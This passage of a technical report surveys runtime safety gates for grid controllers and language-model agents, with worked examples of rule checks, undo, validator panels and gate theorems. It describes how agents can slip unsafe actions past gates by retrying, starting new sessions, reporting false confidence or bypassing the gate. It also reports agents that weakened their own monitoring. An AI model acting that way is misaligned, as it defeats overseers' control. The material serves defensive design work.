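A third agent adjusted 150 generators to bring five busy transmission corridors below 90% of their limits in at most three rounds. The researchers tested the agents on top of the existing automatic voltage and generation controls, so the results show some benefit beyond conventional control. But the line-flow data date from the first half of 2020, and the paper doesn't report how many commands the agents sent to real equipment.

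ISO New England, the region's grid operator, took part in tests of a learned voltage controller. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the operator's grid model, simplified to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. The agent corrected the voltages in one step every time.

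This is encouraging evidence that such agents can handle outages they have not seen. But the 5,000 scenarios repeat the same ten pairs of outages, out of almost 5.8 million possible pairs among 3,400 branches. Shi and colleagues still call practical deployment "nascent".

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators including France's RTE and Germany's 50Hertz, reports that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with hard physical limits. A controller can also score well in tests and still be too unreliable to use. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent to switch connections on a 14-bus grid. It succeeded in 965 of 1,000 week-long scenarios, a rate at which a grid would fail almost twice a year.

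### Finding a network's worst answer

Tests like these sample a network's behaviour, whereas formal verification searches a whole region of inputs for the network's worst output, or proves a limit on how bad that output can be. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this approach to power systems, applying it to networks that classify operating points as safe or unsafe on grids of up to 162 buses.

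*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) extended earlier work to neural networks that choose generator outputs. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. Neural networks can approximate the solution much faster than ordinary solvers can find it, but their answers may break one of those limits.

These networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input through unchanged. Let a be the neuron's input, with bounds L < 0 < U, and let z be its output. A variable b, which is either 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on. Four linear constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

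z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Ub, z ≤ a − L(1 − b).

The third constraint forces z to be 0 when b is 0, and the fourth forces z to equal a when b is 1. The rest of the network is linear, so the whole network can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables that must be 0 or 1. A solver can then search for the demand that makes the network exceed a limit by the most.

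In a simple example, a network with one neuron takes a demand d between 60 and 100 MW and sets a generator to 80 + 5 × max(0, d − 98) MW. The generator's limit is 85 MW. When d is at most 98, the neuron is off and the output is 80 MW. Above 98, the neuron is on and the output rises to 90 MW at d = 100, so the worst violation is 5 MW. Violations occur only when d is above 99, so a test that picks d uniformly at random has a one-in-forty chance of finding one. If violations occurred only when 21 independent loads were all in the top fortieth of their ranges, the chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10^33.

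Venzke and colleagues found large gaps of this kind when they compared the worst violation of a generator limit in 100,000 samples with the worst violation the solver found. The figures are averages over five networks.

| Test grid | Worst in samples | Worst found by solver |
|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 39 buses | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

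The worst violations lay at the edges of the input region. Training the network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use cut these violations by more than 80% on the three grids studied. For the lines of a 57-bus grid, the solver found no possible violation.

One shortcut weakens the claim of proof. Each network had 150 neurons, and to save time the researchers fixed more than half of them as always on or always off because they had never switched in the samples. This excludes every input that would switch a fixed neuron, so the solver's answer is guaranteed to be the true worst case only if no such input exists. The large violations are real either way, but the finding of no violations on the 57-bus lines depends on checking for such inputs.

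The proof also assumes a fixed grid layout. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so covering the N-1 rule would mean repeating the line calculation for up to 186 outages. Solving for the worst generator and line violations takes a reported average of 1.4 minutes, so all 186 would take about four hours. Planners could accept this, but it is too slow for operators who need an answer for an unexpected outage.

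### Larger grids and looser bounds

The 2020 method cannot check a voltage controller because it used DC power flow, a linear approximation that treats voltages as constant. The full AC equations are nonlinear, and adding them to the mixed-integer program often makes it too hard to solve. *Closing the Loop*, a 2022 paper on a planned North Sea wind hub, found that its stability calculation was too intractable to provide worst-case guarantees.

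In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) handle the full equations on grids of up to 793 buses by accepting bounds instead of exact answers. Their method encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines and carries the bounds through to the output. This is fast but overestimates the worst case. They include the bound in the training score, so training reduces it along with the ordinary errors. After training, a slower verifier tightens the bound.

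| 793-bus network that predicts voltages | Ordinary training | Training against the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit on voltage violations | 53.0 per unit | 0.35 per unit |
| Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 per unit | 0.05 per unit |
| Match to active power demand at individual loads | 89.5% | 84.9% |

The second network's true worst violation is between 0.05 and 0.35 per unit. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 0.35 may still be too large for widespread use, and it is clearly too large for a grid with a permitted band of about 0.1. Training against the bound also made the network worse at matching demand at individual loads, and a grid must keep supply and demand balanced.

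Their alternative network predicts only generator set-points, and an ordinary power-flow solver calculates the rest. The solver guarantees balance, but the verifier cannot analyse the solver's repeated calculations, so line flows remain unverified. This version is 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimisation, compared with at least 6,780 times for the network that predicts voltages.

Simple limits on a neural network's outputs help less in a power grid than they would in a chemical plant. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can easily hold a generator at its maximum. But if the neural network's output is 270 MW more than the generator can supply, another generator has to provide that power, and the new flows may overload a line.

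Work on speed and scale continued in 2026. *E-Globe* (2026) tightens both the upper and lower bounds, and describes power grids as slow to adopt neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes AC power-flow networks among its benchmarks. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) relies on sampling instead. It retrains its networks on every counterexample it finds, then tests them on a larger set. Finding no counterexamples in that set supports only a statistical claim.

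A controller like the one in Jiangsu may not need a proof over the whole region, because a power-flow program can check each command. A proof is more useful when there is no time for that check, or when engineers want to know how bad the network's commands could be if the check failed.

### What grid organisations advise

ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning mainly for tasks other than directly controlling the grid. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its deployed tools forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers. ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in market data, some of which had gone unnoticed for over six months.

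For real-time operation, ERCOT proposes tools that give operators information and recommendations, including some built on language models. It also sees machine learning as a way to speed up optimal power flow studies, which currently take so long that staff must limit how many they run. That seems a good place to start, since a network could screen thousands of cases and an ordinary solver could recheck the ones it flags, though the recheck would miss any case the network wrongly passed.

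ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. It also has to follow the critical infrastructure standards of NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid. ERCOT thinks NERC may need to revise some definitions in those standards before grid operators can properly use cloud computing, on which machine learning often depends.

In Idaho National Laboratory's *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) tie the amount of automation to the consequences of a mistake. They say that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a fallback and the option of manual control, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. They find no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. The EU's AI Act will treat safety components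 in electricity supply as high-risk.

The lack of rules matters most for small utilities. Stewart and colleagues note that these companies often buy finished tools, have little power to demand changes from suppliers, and face lighter regulation than large ones. A small utility may therefore lack both the staff to test a learned controller and a regulator that requires testing.

A neural network that only advises operators is attractive because a utility can try it without changing who controls the grid. If the network fails, the operators carry on as before. The utility also doesn't have to prove that the network is safe on its own, but it must rely on the operators to catch the network's mistakes.

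### The operator as a safeguard

How much the operator can catch depends first on time. The faster tasks leave no room for human approval.

| Task | Time available | Can an operator check a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | Milliseconds | No |
| Regulating a generator's voltage | Several seconds | No |
| Correcting voltages across a zone | Several minutes | Briefly |
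| Setting targets to reduce losses | 15 minutes to several hours | Yes |

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2019) in the US reported that a learned emergency controller could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% in early studies, and offered it as decision support for operators. Decision support is poorly suited to emergencies that develop in seconds. The operator can only approve the action in advance or let the controller act alone, and both options require an automatic safeguard.

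Operators with enough time may still come to trust the tool too much. A tool that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, an operator will see a dangerous one about once every hundred shifts, after thousands of good ones. Running around the clock, the tool would make about ten dangerous recommendations a year. If operators missed one in ten, which is HSE's rate for failed responses to alarms, about one a year would get through. They may miss more, because a bad recommendation usually arrives without an alarm.

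The operator's check may also miss the same errors as the tool. Few people can calculate the flows on a hundred lines in their heads, so an operator would probably run the same power-flow program on the same snapshot. If the snapshot shows a broken line as connected, the agent, the automatic check and the operator's screen will all be wrong. Before the 2003 blackout, an Ohio utility's alarm software failed without its operators realising. Independent measurements would add more protection than a second person looking at the same screen.

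The third difficulty is keeping operators in practice. Stewart and colleagues warn that the grid's growing complexity and its reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the system. Grid companies can counter this with regular simulator exercises in which the tool is absent or deliberately wrong. They could also sometimes ask operators to choose an action before seeing the tool's recommendation, which would show how often the two differ.

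For voltage control, the better fallback is usually the existing automatic system, which already runs day and night. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic* suggests that learned agents would be especially useful when conventional controls fail or are down for maintenance. But the automatic fallback is unavailable at those times, so if the agent fails, operators must take over a task they rarely perform by hand. A grid company that wants to use an agent in these conditions should first show that its operators can still do the job without it.

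## Language-model agents in industrial control and cloud operations

The learned controllers in chemical plants, buildings and grids had fixed tasks and short lists of outputs, such as two valve positions or a dozen cooling settings. A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a large AI model, usually a language model, that plans and takes actions with software tools across many kinds of task. It can write commands that no engineer listed in advance, so engineers cannot set a limit for each output as they did for water temperatures.

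The official advice for industrial plants is to keep language models out of safety decisions. Researchers have instead tried runtime assurance mostly for agents that operate computer systems, especially in cloud computing.

### Official advice for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but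 false information.

The guidance sorts uses of AI by the levels of the Purdue model, a common way to describe the layers of an industrial network.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None; the devices supply training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Models that warn of equipment faults |
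| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data or improve workflows |

These levels describe typical practice, so they do not forbid a language model at level 2. The guidance is also voluntary. It recommends that owners limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation, and should set thresholds for doing so.

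CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This is the strongest of the safeguards, because it isolates the model as a sandbox would. The advice on thresholds is weaker, because the agencies let the owner choose a threshold, which could trigger the fallback too late for it to recover.

### A language model for grid alarms

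The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has put a language model closer to live operations than the business networks in CISA's table. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa, a tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. An operator can ask for voltage alarms or "chattering" alarms, for example, and get a diagram, a table and a written explanation. The tool can run on a company's own server without an internet connection. The early online version covers a single substation.

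EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but its presentation gives no error rates. The claim is plausible for the table if an ordinary database search produces the rows, but less convincing for the whole answer. For example, if an operator asks for alarms since a storm began and the search starts an hour late, the list will be incomplete even though every row is real.

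Finding and explaining alarms is not a safety decision, so this use is compatible with the agencies' advice. But in 2026 EPRI added "basic suggested actions". A utility should measure how often these suggestions are wrong before it relies on operators to catch the mistakes.

EPRI's other agent tool, Raphson, runs planning studies in simulation software after an engineer approves the scope of work. One of its roles is checking how protective relays work together and updating their settings. Raphson works offline, but a wrong setting that reached the relays would be a systematic failure in the protection itself, like the trip set to 41 bar instead of 14. Its output therefore needs at least as much checking as advice from the alarm tool.

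### An agent and a full disk

Suppose a company asks an agent to keep a storage volume less than 80% full. The volume holds 1,000 GB, of which 950 GB are in use. The agent could move 200 GB of old log files to a spare volume, or delete 200 GB from a backup folder called "active". Either would leave the volume 75% full.

The second action is adapted from a motivating scenario in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026). In the paper, the agent takes "active" to mean that the system is still compiling the backups, when the folder actually holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The deletion command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, but if a disk fails afterwards, the company cannot recover the data.

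A pressure trip can protect a vessel by monitoring a single measurement, but a disk gauge can show the same 75% whether an agent deleted unneeded files or needed ones. A safeguard against bad deletions therefore also has to check what the files are for or be able to restore them.

### Rules checked before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that software checks after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. For the full disk, the trigger could be any system command, the condition could be that the command deletes files, and the response could be to request a person's approval. The software can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the language model to reconsider. Evaluating a rule's condition takes a few milliseconds, while an average run of the code-writing agent takes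 about 25 seconds.

In the main test, that agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, each with one handwritten rule. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a figure above 90%, which matches their data if you exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless.

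In tests with an agent that controls a robotic arm, handwritten rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of permitted objects, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. A list of permitted objects is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also prevents pouring onto objects that the rule's writer never considered.

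Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model, were less reliable. They caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the system files named in the examples and missed similar files in the same folder. For the robotic arm, the rules probably missed about three in ten risky cases, since the paper reports a recall of 71%. It also reports that they stopped 95.6% of risky cases, but it gives the same figure for precision. In driving scenarios, o1's rules prevented five of eight violations, while handwritten rules prevented all eight.

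These tests show that rules can catch risks their writers already know about. A rule that protects named backup folders would not help if nobody had listed the "active" folder. Sending every deletion to a person for review would catch the mistake if that person knew what the folder was for, but it would also interrupt routine cleaning.

### Undo as a substitute for a fallback controller

Engineers rarely have a simple, verified controller that could take over a whole cloud system, but they can often return it to an earlier state. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use this ability to let agents repair cloud failures without human approval. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. The severity of a failure is

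μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy servers, and the weights w are positive. A crash of the whole system counts as infinite severity.

The system records its state before each attempt of up to 20 commands. It keeps the changes if it has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, it undoes them all. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent returns the severity to 15. In another, moving work off a server raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and the system keeps the change.

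The proof works step by step, like the one for Simplex. If the severity starts at b and no attempt ends with a higher severity than it started with, the severity between attempts never exceeds b. But severity can rise during an attempt. In the first example, customers experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes. The limit of 20 commands alone does not limit how long an attempt takes or how much damage it does.

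The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore blocks actions that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for application data and outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, in tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Newer models would probably repair more, but they would not make undoing an action more exact. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, lists rollback rules among several safeguards for agents. The evidence for these agents comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

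In the disk example, the original volume holds 750 GB after the agent moves 200 GB of logs off it. Moving the logs back requires 200 GB of free space, so the undo works only while the volume holds no more than 800 GB. If the database grows by 10 GB an hour, the agent has only five hours to reverse its action. The 800 GB limit acts as the edge of a recoverable region, and a monitor would have to trigger the undo before the volume reached it.

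The other action, deleting the "active" folder, is harder to catch. STRATUS would turn the deletion into a move, so the restore copies would survive on the spare volume. But the disk alert would clear, and the severity would fall because its formula has no term for a missing restore copy, so the system would keep the change. A recovery program that later looked in the old folder would find nothing, and by then someone might have emptied the spare volume.

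*Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act on its own. The agent also needs a record of the earlier state, authority to restore it, a tested way to do so, and protection for work done since, and its action must have no irreversible effects outside the system. The paper's experiments found exceptions even in ordinary tools, including one in the version-control program Git.

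Some researchers build an undo function into each tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool saves what it needs to reverse its action before acting, and keeps a script that can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies all the tables. These copies need storage space, which the agent with the full disk lacks. CoAgent also discards the saved copy once the agent's session commits its changes, so it cannot reverse a mistake that someone notices a week later.

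Sent emails and completed payments can't truly be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversing an action from compensating for it, such as by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice. The recipient may already have acted on the notice. An agent also may not know whether its action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a test with 36 fault scenarios, describes a payment that goes through although the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the capability researchers have developed least, and that rollback of outside effects is rarer still.

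### A vote before the change

An action that cannot be undone has to be checked before it is carried out. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent cannot change the cloud system directly. It submits a proposal listing the intended changes, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the supporting evidence. A panel of other language-model agents, called validators, reviews the proposal and votes on it. Validators have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, and can read the relevant data but not change anything. A separate gate carries out the proposal only if the votes meet a threshold and no critical specialist has vetoed it with high confidence.

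The threshold and the size of the panel depend on a risk score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), with R₀ = max(BP, γI, λD).

B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege required, I the irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. The constants γ, λ and η weight the last three factors. The formula takes the largest source of risk instead of an average, so a harmless feature cannot offset a dangerous one.

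Suppose γ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and U is 0.4 for both disk actions. Deleting files has an irreversibility of 1, so R₀ is 0.9 and the deletion scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the largest term for moving the logs is 0.1, the move scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The deletion would therefore go to a larger panel and have to meet a stricter threshold, even if nobody had realised what "active" meant.

He and Yu tested the method on invented changes to cloud systems, most of them generated from templates. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe proposals, each tried five times.

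| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel did far better than the alternatives on this test. The 0.3% is about two wrong approvals in 600 runs, but the runs were not independent because each of the 120 proposals was run five times. Even a perfect record on 120 independent proposals would support only a failure rate below about 2.5%, by the 3/n rule. As probabilities of failure on demand, 0.3% would be in the SIL 2 range and 2.5% in the SIL 1 range. Neither figure could support a SIL claim by itself, and real proposals may differ from the templates.

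In a further calculation, He and Yu assumed that the validators' errors were fully correlated, and the share of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. He and Yu guarantee that no change can bypass the gate, but not that every approved change is safe. The check adds a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. This delay is acceptable for a configuration change but too long for regulating a generator's voltage.

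### Simplex across a hierarchy

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex "across a hierarchy rather than a single loop". The system handles engineering and operations tasks, such as simulating the airflow around an aircraft. Planning agents set out the work, action agents choose specific settings, and navigation agents operate the software. A rules engine checks every consequential action against units, ranges and hard limits. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, give it lower priority, start a fallback or refer it to a person.

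Language models translate people's requests into a structured format and help them review evidence. Trusted conventional software, such as a physics solver, makes the final decision. The researchers agree with the cyber agencies that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions.

The results mostly measure performance rather than safety. In a test on 312 aircraft surfaces, turning off the rules reduced a quality measure for simulation grids from 98% to 85%. Turning off one learned component reduced it by 23 points, and turning off another reduced it by 18. Over 100 cases, the full workflow raised the share of successful airflow simulations from under 1% to 74%. A failed simulation wastes computing time but endangers nobody, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the rules engine would stop a dangerous command.

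GURU also operates ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data. Extra reference material and training raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. In earlier exploration, several commands ran without an error but did not do what was requested. An assurance system that checked only for error messages would have counted these as successes.

The design closest to industrial control is for a small nuclear reactor. The rules engine would reject any command to the reactor's control drums if the predicted reactivity or fuel temperature exceeded its limit. Several parts of this application are still research goals.

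### The missing recoverable region

Simplex relies on a plant model, a measured state, a fallback and a recoverable region. The four systems for agents replace these parts in different ways.

| System | Plant model | Measured state | Fallback | Recoverable region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Missing; rules take its place | The proposed action and the agent's observations | Stop, ask a person or run a preset action | Missing |
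| STRATUS | Mostly missing; it tries repairs on the real system | Alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy servers | Undo | Assumed to include every state an attempt can reach |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | The validators' judgement | A snapshot of the system and the agent's evidence | Reject the proposal | Missing; the risk score only estimates irreversibility |
| GURU | A physics solver, where one exists | Sensor readings, simulation results or software state | Trusted software or a person | Hard limits, without a general proof of recovery |

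The missing region matters even when the fallback is to do nothing. If AgentSpec stops the agent or a panel rejects its proposal, the disk keeps filling. At 10 GB an hour, a volume with 50 GB free fills in five hours, after which the database can't write to it. Doing nothing is safe only if something else frees space before then.

A better simulation would solve only part of the problem. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out that a digital twin, a continuously updated virtual copy of a system, can predict an action's effect but does not determine whether to allow it. They also warn that decisions that are acceptable separately can conflict. For example, one agent might move logs to the spare volume, and another might delete them because that volume is filling up. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but this does not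 prevent an agent outside the system from making changes at the same time.

For a narrow task, engineers can supply all four parts. They could give the disk agent a tool that moves only logs older than 30 days from listed folders and cannot delete anything. The model would be simple arithmetic, and the measured state would be the free space on both volumes. The fallback would be to move the files back, which works as long as the original volume has room for them and nobody else can change the copies. An assessor could check this arrangement without knowing how the language model works, but the agent could no longer respond to a full disk in any other way.

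## When a safety gate works regardless of what is behind it

A safety gate checks every proposed action before a machine or program carries it out. In runtime assurance, the safety argument is meant to depend only on the gate and its fallback, so a company can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument. This is especially attractive for language-model agents, because suppliers replace the underlying models so often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves when the safety argument is independent of the controller, and shows that a common way of building gates breaks that independence.

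### How retrying weakens a gate

Suppose a gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. When it rejects an action, the planner behind it proposes another. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k proposals is

1 − (1 − α)^k,

where α is the error rate for a single proposal.

| Unsafe proposals tried | Gate that admits 5% | Gate that admits 0.3% |
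|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

He and Yu's mixed panel of language models approved unsafe changes to cloud systems at a rate of 0.3%. A planner can get an unsafe change past the gate without trying to beat it because, as Wan and colleagues point out, people normally let such planners retry after a rejection or pick from several candidates.

These figures depend on how the gate's errors are related. Ten tries are no more dangerous than one if the gate makes the same error on every proposal, but they have a 50% chance of getting an unsafe action through if its errors never coincide, because the individual rates add up. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related could allow only ten tries and cut the error rate to 0.5% per proposal, which keeps the total risk at 5% or less. But a stricter test also rejects more safe actions, and an agent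 might escape the limit by starting a new session.

### Certifying the whole set of actions

The remedy is to calculate a complete set of allowed actions for the current situation and carry out a proposal only if it belongs to that set. Wan and colleagues call an action viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over. Let V(x) be the viable actions when the system is in state x, and S the set that the gate allows. The gate is "setwise sound" at level α if

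P(S ⊄ V(x)) ≤ α,

meaning that the probability of the allowed set containing even one nonviable action is at most α.

The first part of their main theorem concerns a single decision. It states that, for the worst possible controller,

P(the system carries out a nonviable proposal) = P(S ⊄ V(x)).

If the set of actions the gate allows contains no nonviable action, no controller can get one through, but if it contains one, a controller with enough information about the system can choose it. Setwise soundness is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on nonviable proposals that holds for every controller. The proof assumes that the controller cannot bypass the gate and that the sets meet a technical condition, which always holds when the number of possible actions is finite.

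In the one-variable plant from the discussion of Simplex, the state must not exceed 0.9. If the gate has an accurate reading of 0.8, it can allow commands from −1 to about 0.15. It would block every command above 0.15, however many the planner submitted.

Now suppose the reading may be wrong by 0.1, so the true state is between 0.7 and 0.9. The gate must allow only commands that are viable throughout that range, which are those from −1 to −0.9. The worse sensor leaves the controller less freedom, but the plant stays within its limit.

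The second part of the theorem covers a series of T decisions:

P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here α_t limits the setwise risk at decision t for any controller. The engineers must also show in advance that viable actions and the fallback keep the system safe, and η is the chance that this argument fails, for instance because a disturbance is larger than they allowed for. If these conditions hold and nothing bypasses the gate, the bound holds even if an attacker replaces the controller halfway through. A poor controller triggers the fallback more often but doesn't change the bound.

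Setwise soundness is not necessary for avoiding accidents. A nonviable action lacks a proof of safety, but it may turn out to be harmless.

A gate that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a setwise risk of one in a million per decision adds up to about 10% a year. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining the uncertainty to the estimate of the state. The gate uses a fixed calculation to find the actions that are viable in every state within an estimated range. The total risk is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the estimated range at any time in the period.

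Engineers have to calculate Γ for all the measurements together, because if 13 independent measurements each have a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges contain their true values only 51% of the time. Simplex and barrier-function filters are special cases of the theorem in which the gate has the exact state.

### The no-bypass condition

The gate must control the only route from the controller to the equipment. Even a perfect gate gives no protection when the controller can bypass it. Engineers can check for this in a chemical plant by tracing the wiring. An agent with a command line, a browser and stored passwords has many more routes, including through the gate's own settings. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, the kind of breach this condition rules out.

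A controller can also get around a gate by influencing the gate's decision. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that waives its test when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports high confidence is then never tested. Letting the controller's suggestions remove actions from a certified set is harmless, however, because they can only make the set smaller. The panel described by He and Yu is somewhere between these cases, since the agent supplies evidence for its own proposal but the reviewers can also read the data.

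The theorem covers one gate on one route. Two gates could each correctly allow an action that conflicts with the other's. For example, one could allow moving logs to a spare volume while the other allows emptying that volume. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redo the calculation for several gates.

### When two situations look alike

Even a well-built gate depends on what it can observe. Suppose an action is viable in situation x but not in situation x′. Let α be the gate's setwise risk in x′, and let r be the probability that it refuses the action in x, where the action would be fine. (The paper writes β for r.) Let δ measure how well the gate's information separates the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. The second theorem states that

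α + r + δ ≥ 1.

The gate allows the action in x with probability 1 − r. Its information differs between the situations by at most δ, so it must allow the same action in x′ with probability at least 1 − r − δ. That probability cannot exceed α, which proves the theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed procedure for gathering information and deciding, and a situation that does not change during the decision. It makes no assumption about the type of sensor or how sophisticated the gate is.

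A gate for the agent with the full disk faces this problem, because the "active" folder might hold either leftovers or the company's only restore copies. If everything the gate can read is the same in both cases, δ is 0, and a gate that allows the disastrous deletion at most 1% of the time must refuse the harmless deletion at least 99% of the time. If a backup catalogue raises δ to 0.9, a gate with the same 1% limit could refuse as few as 9% of harmless deletions. A better language model, whether behind the gate or inside it, cannot supply the missing information.

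Designers can still avoid the dilemma without finding out what is in the folder. They can make the dangerous situation impossible, for example by keeping restore copies where the agent cannot reach them. They can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving old logs, or hand control to the fallback.

### Two protections with a shared cause

A designer who does not fully trust one gate may add another. If each gate fails to stop an unsafe action with probability 0.01 and the two fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. As with the three voting networks, common-cause failures make this figure far too low.

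Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which engineers have used for this problem since 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each protection's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then about

((1 − β)p)² + βp.

| Shared fraction β | Probability that both fail, for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
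| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 40% | 0.0040 |

When β is 10%, the shared causes account for over nine-tenths of the total. The second gate can then reduce failures at most tenfold, no matter how rarely the gates fail separately.

IEC 61508 includes a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β, on topics such as physical separation, design diversity and staff training. The resulting estimates range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. The ranges were also meant for hardware, so they are a poor guide to how often two language models will make the same mistake.

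### Independently written programs

Software designers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which ran a million more.

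The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Some remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The specification was clear on this point, so a better one would not have helped. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one small application. They conclude that voting among versions may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures suggest, not that it is useless.

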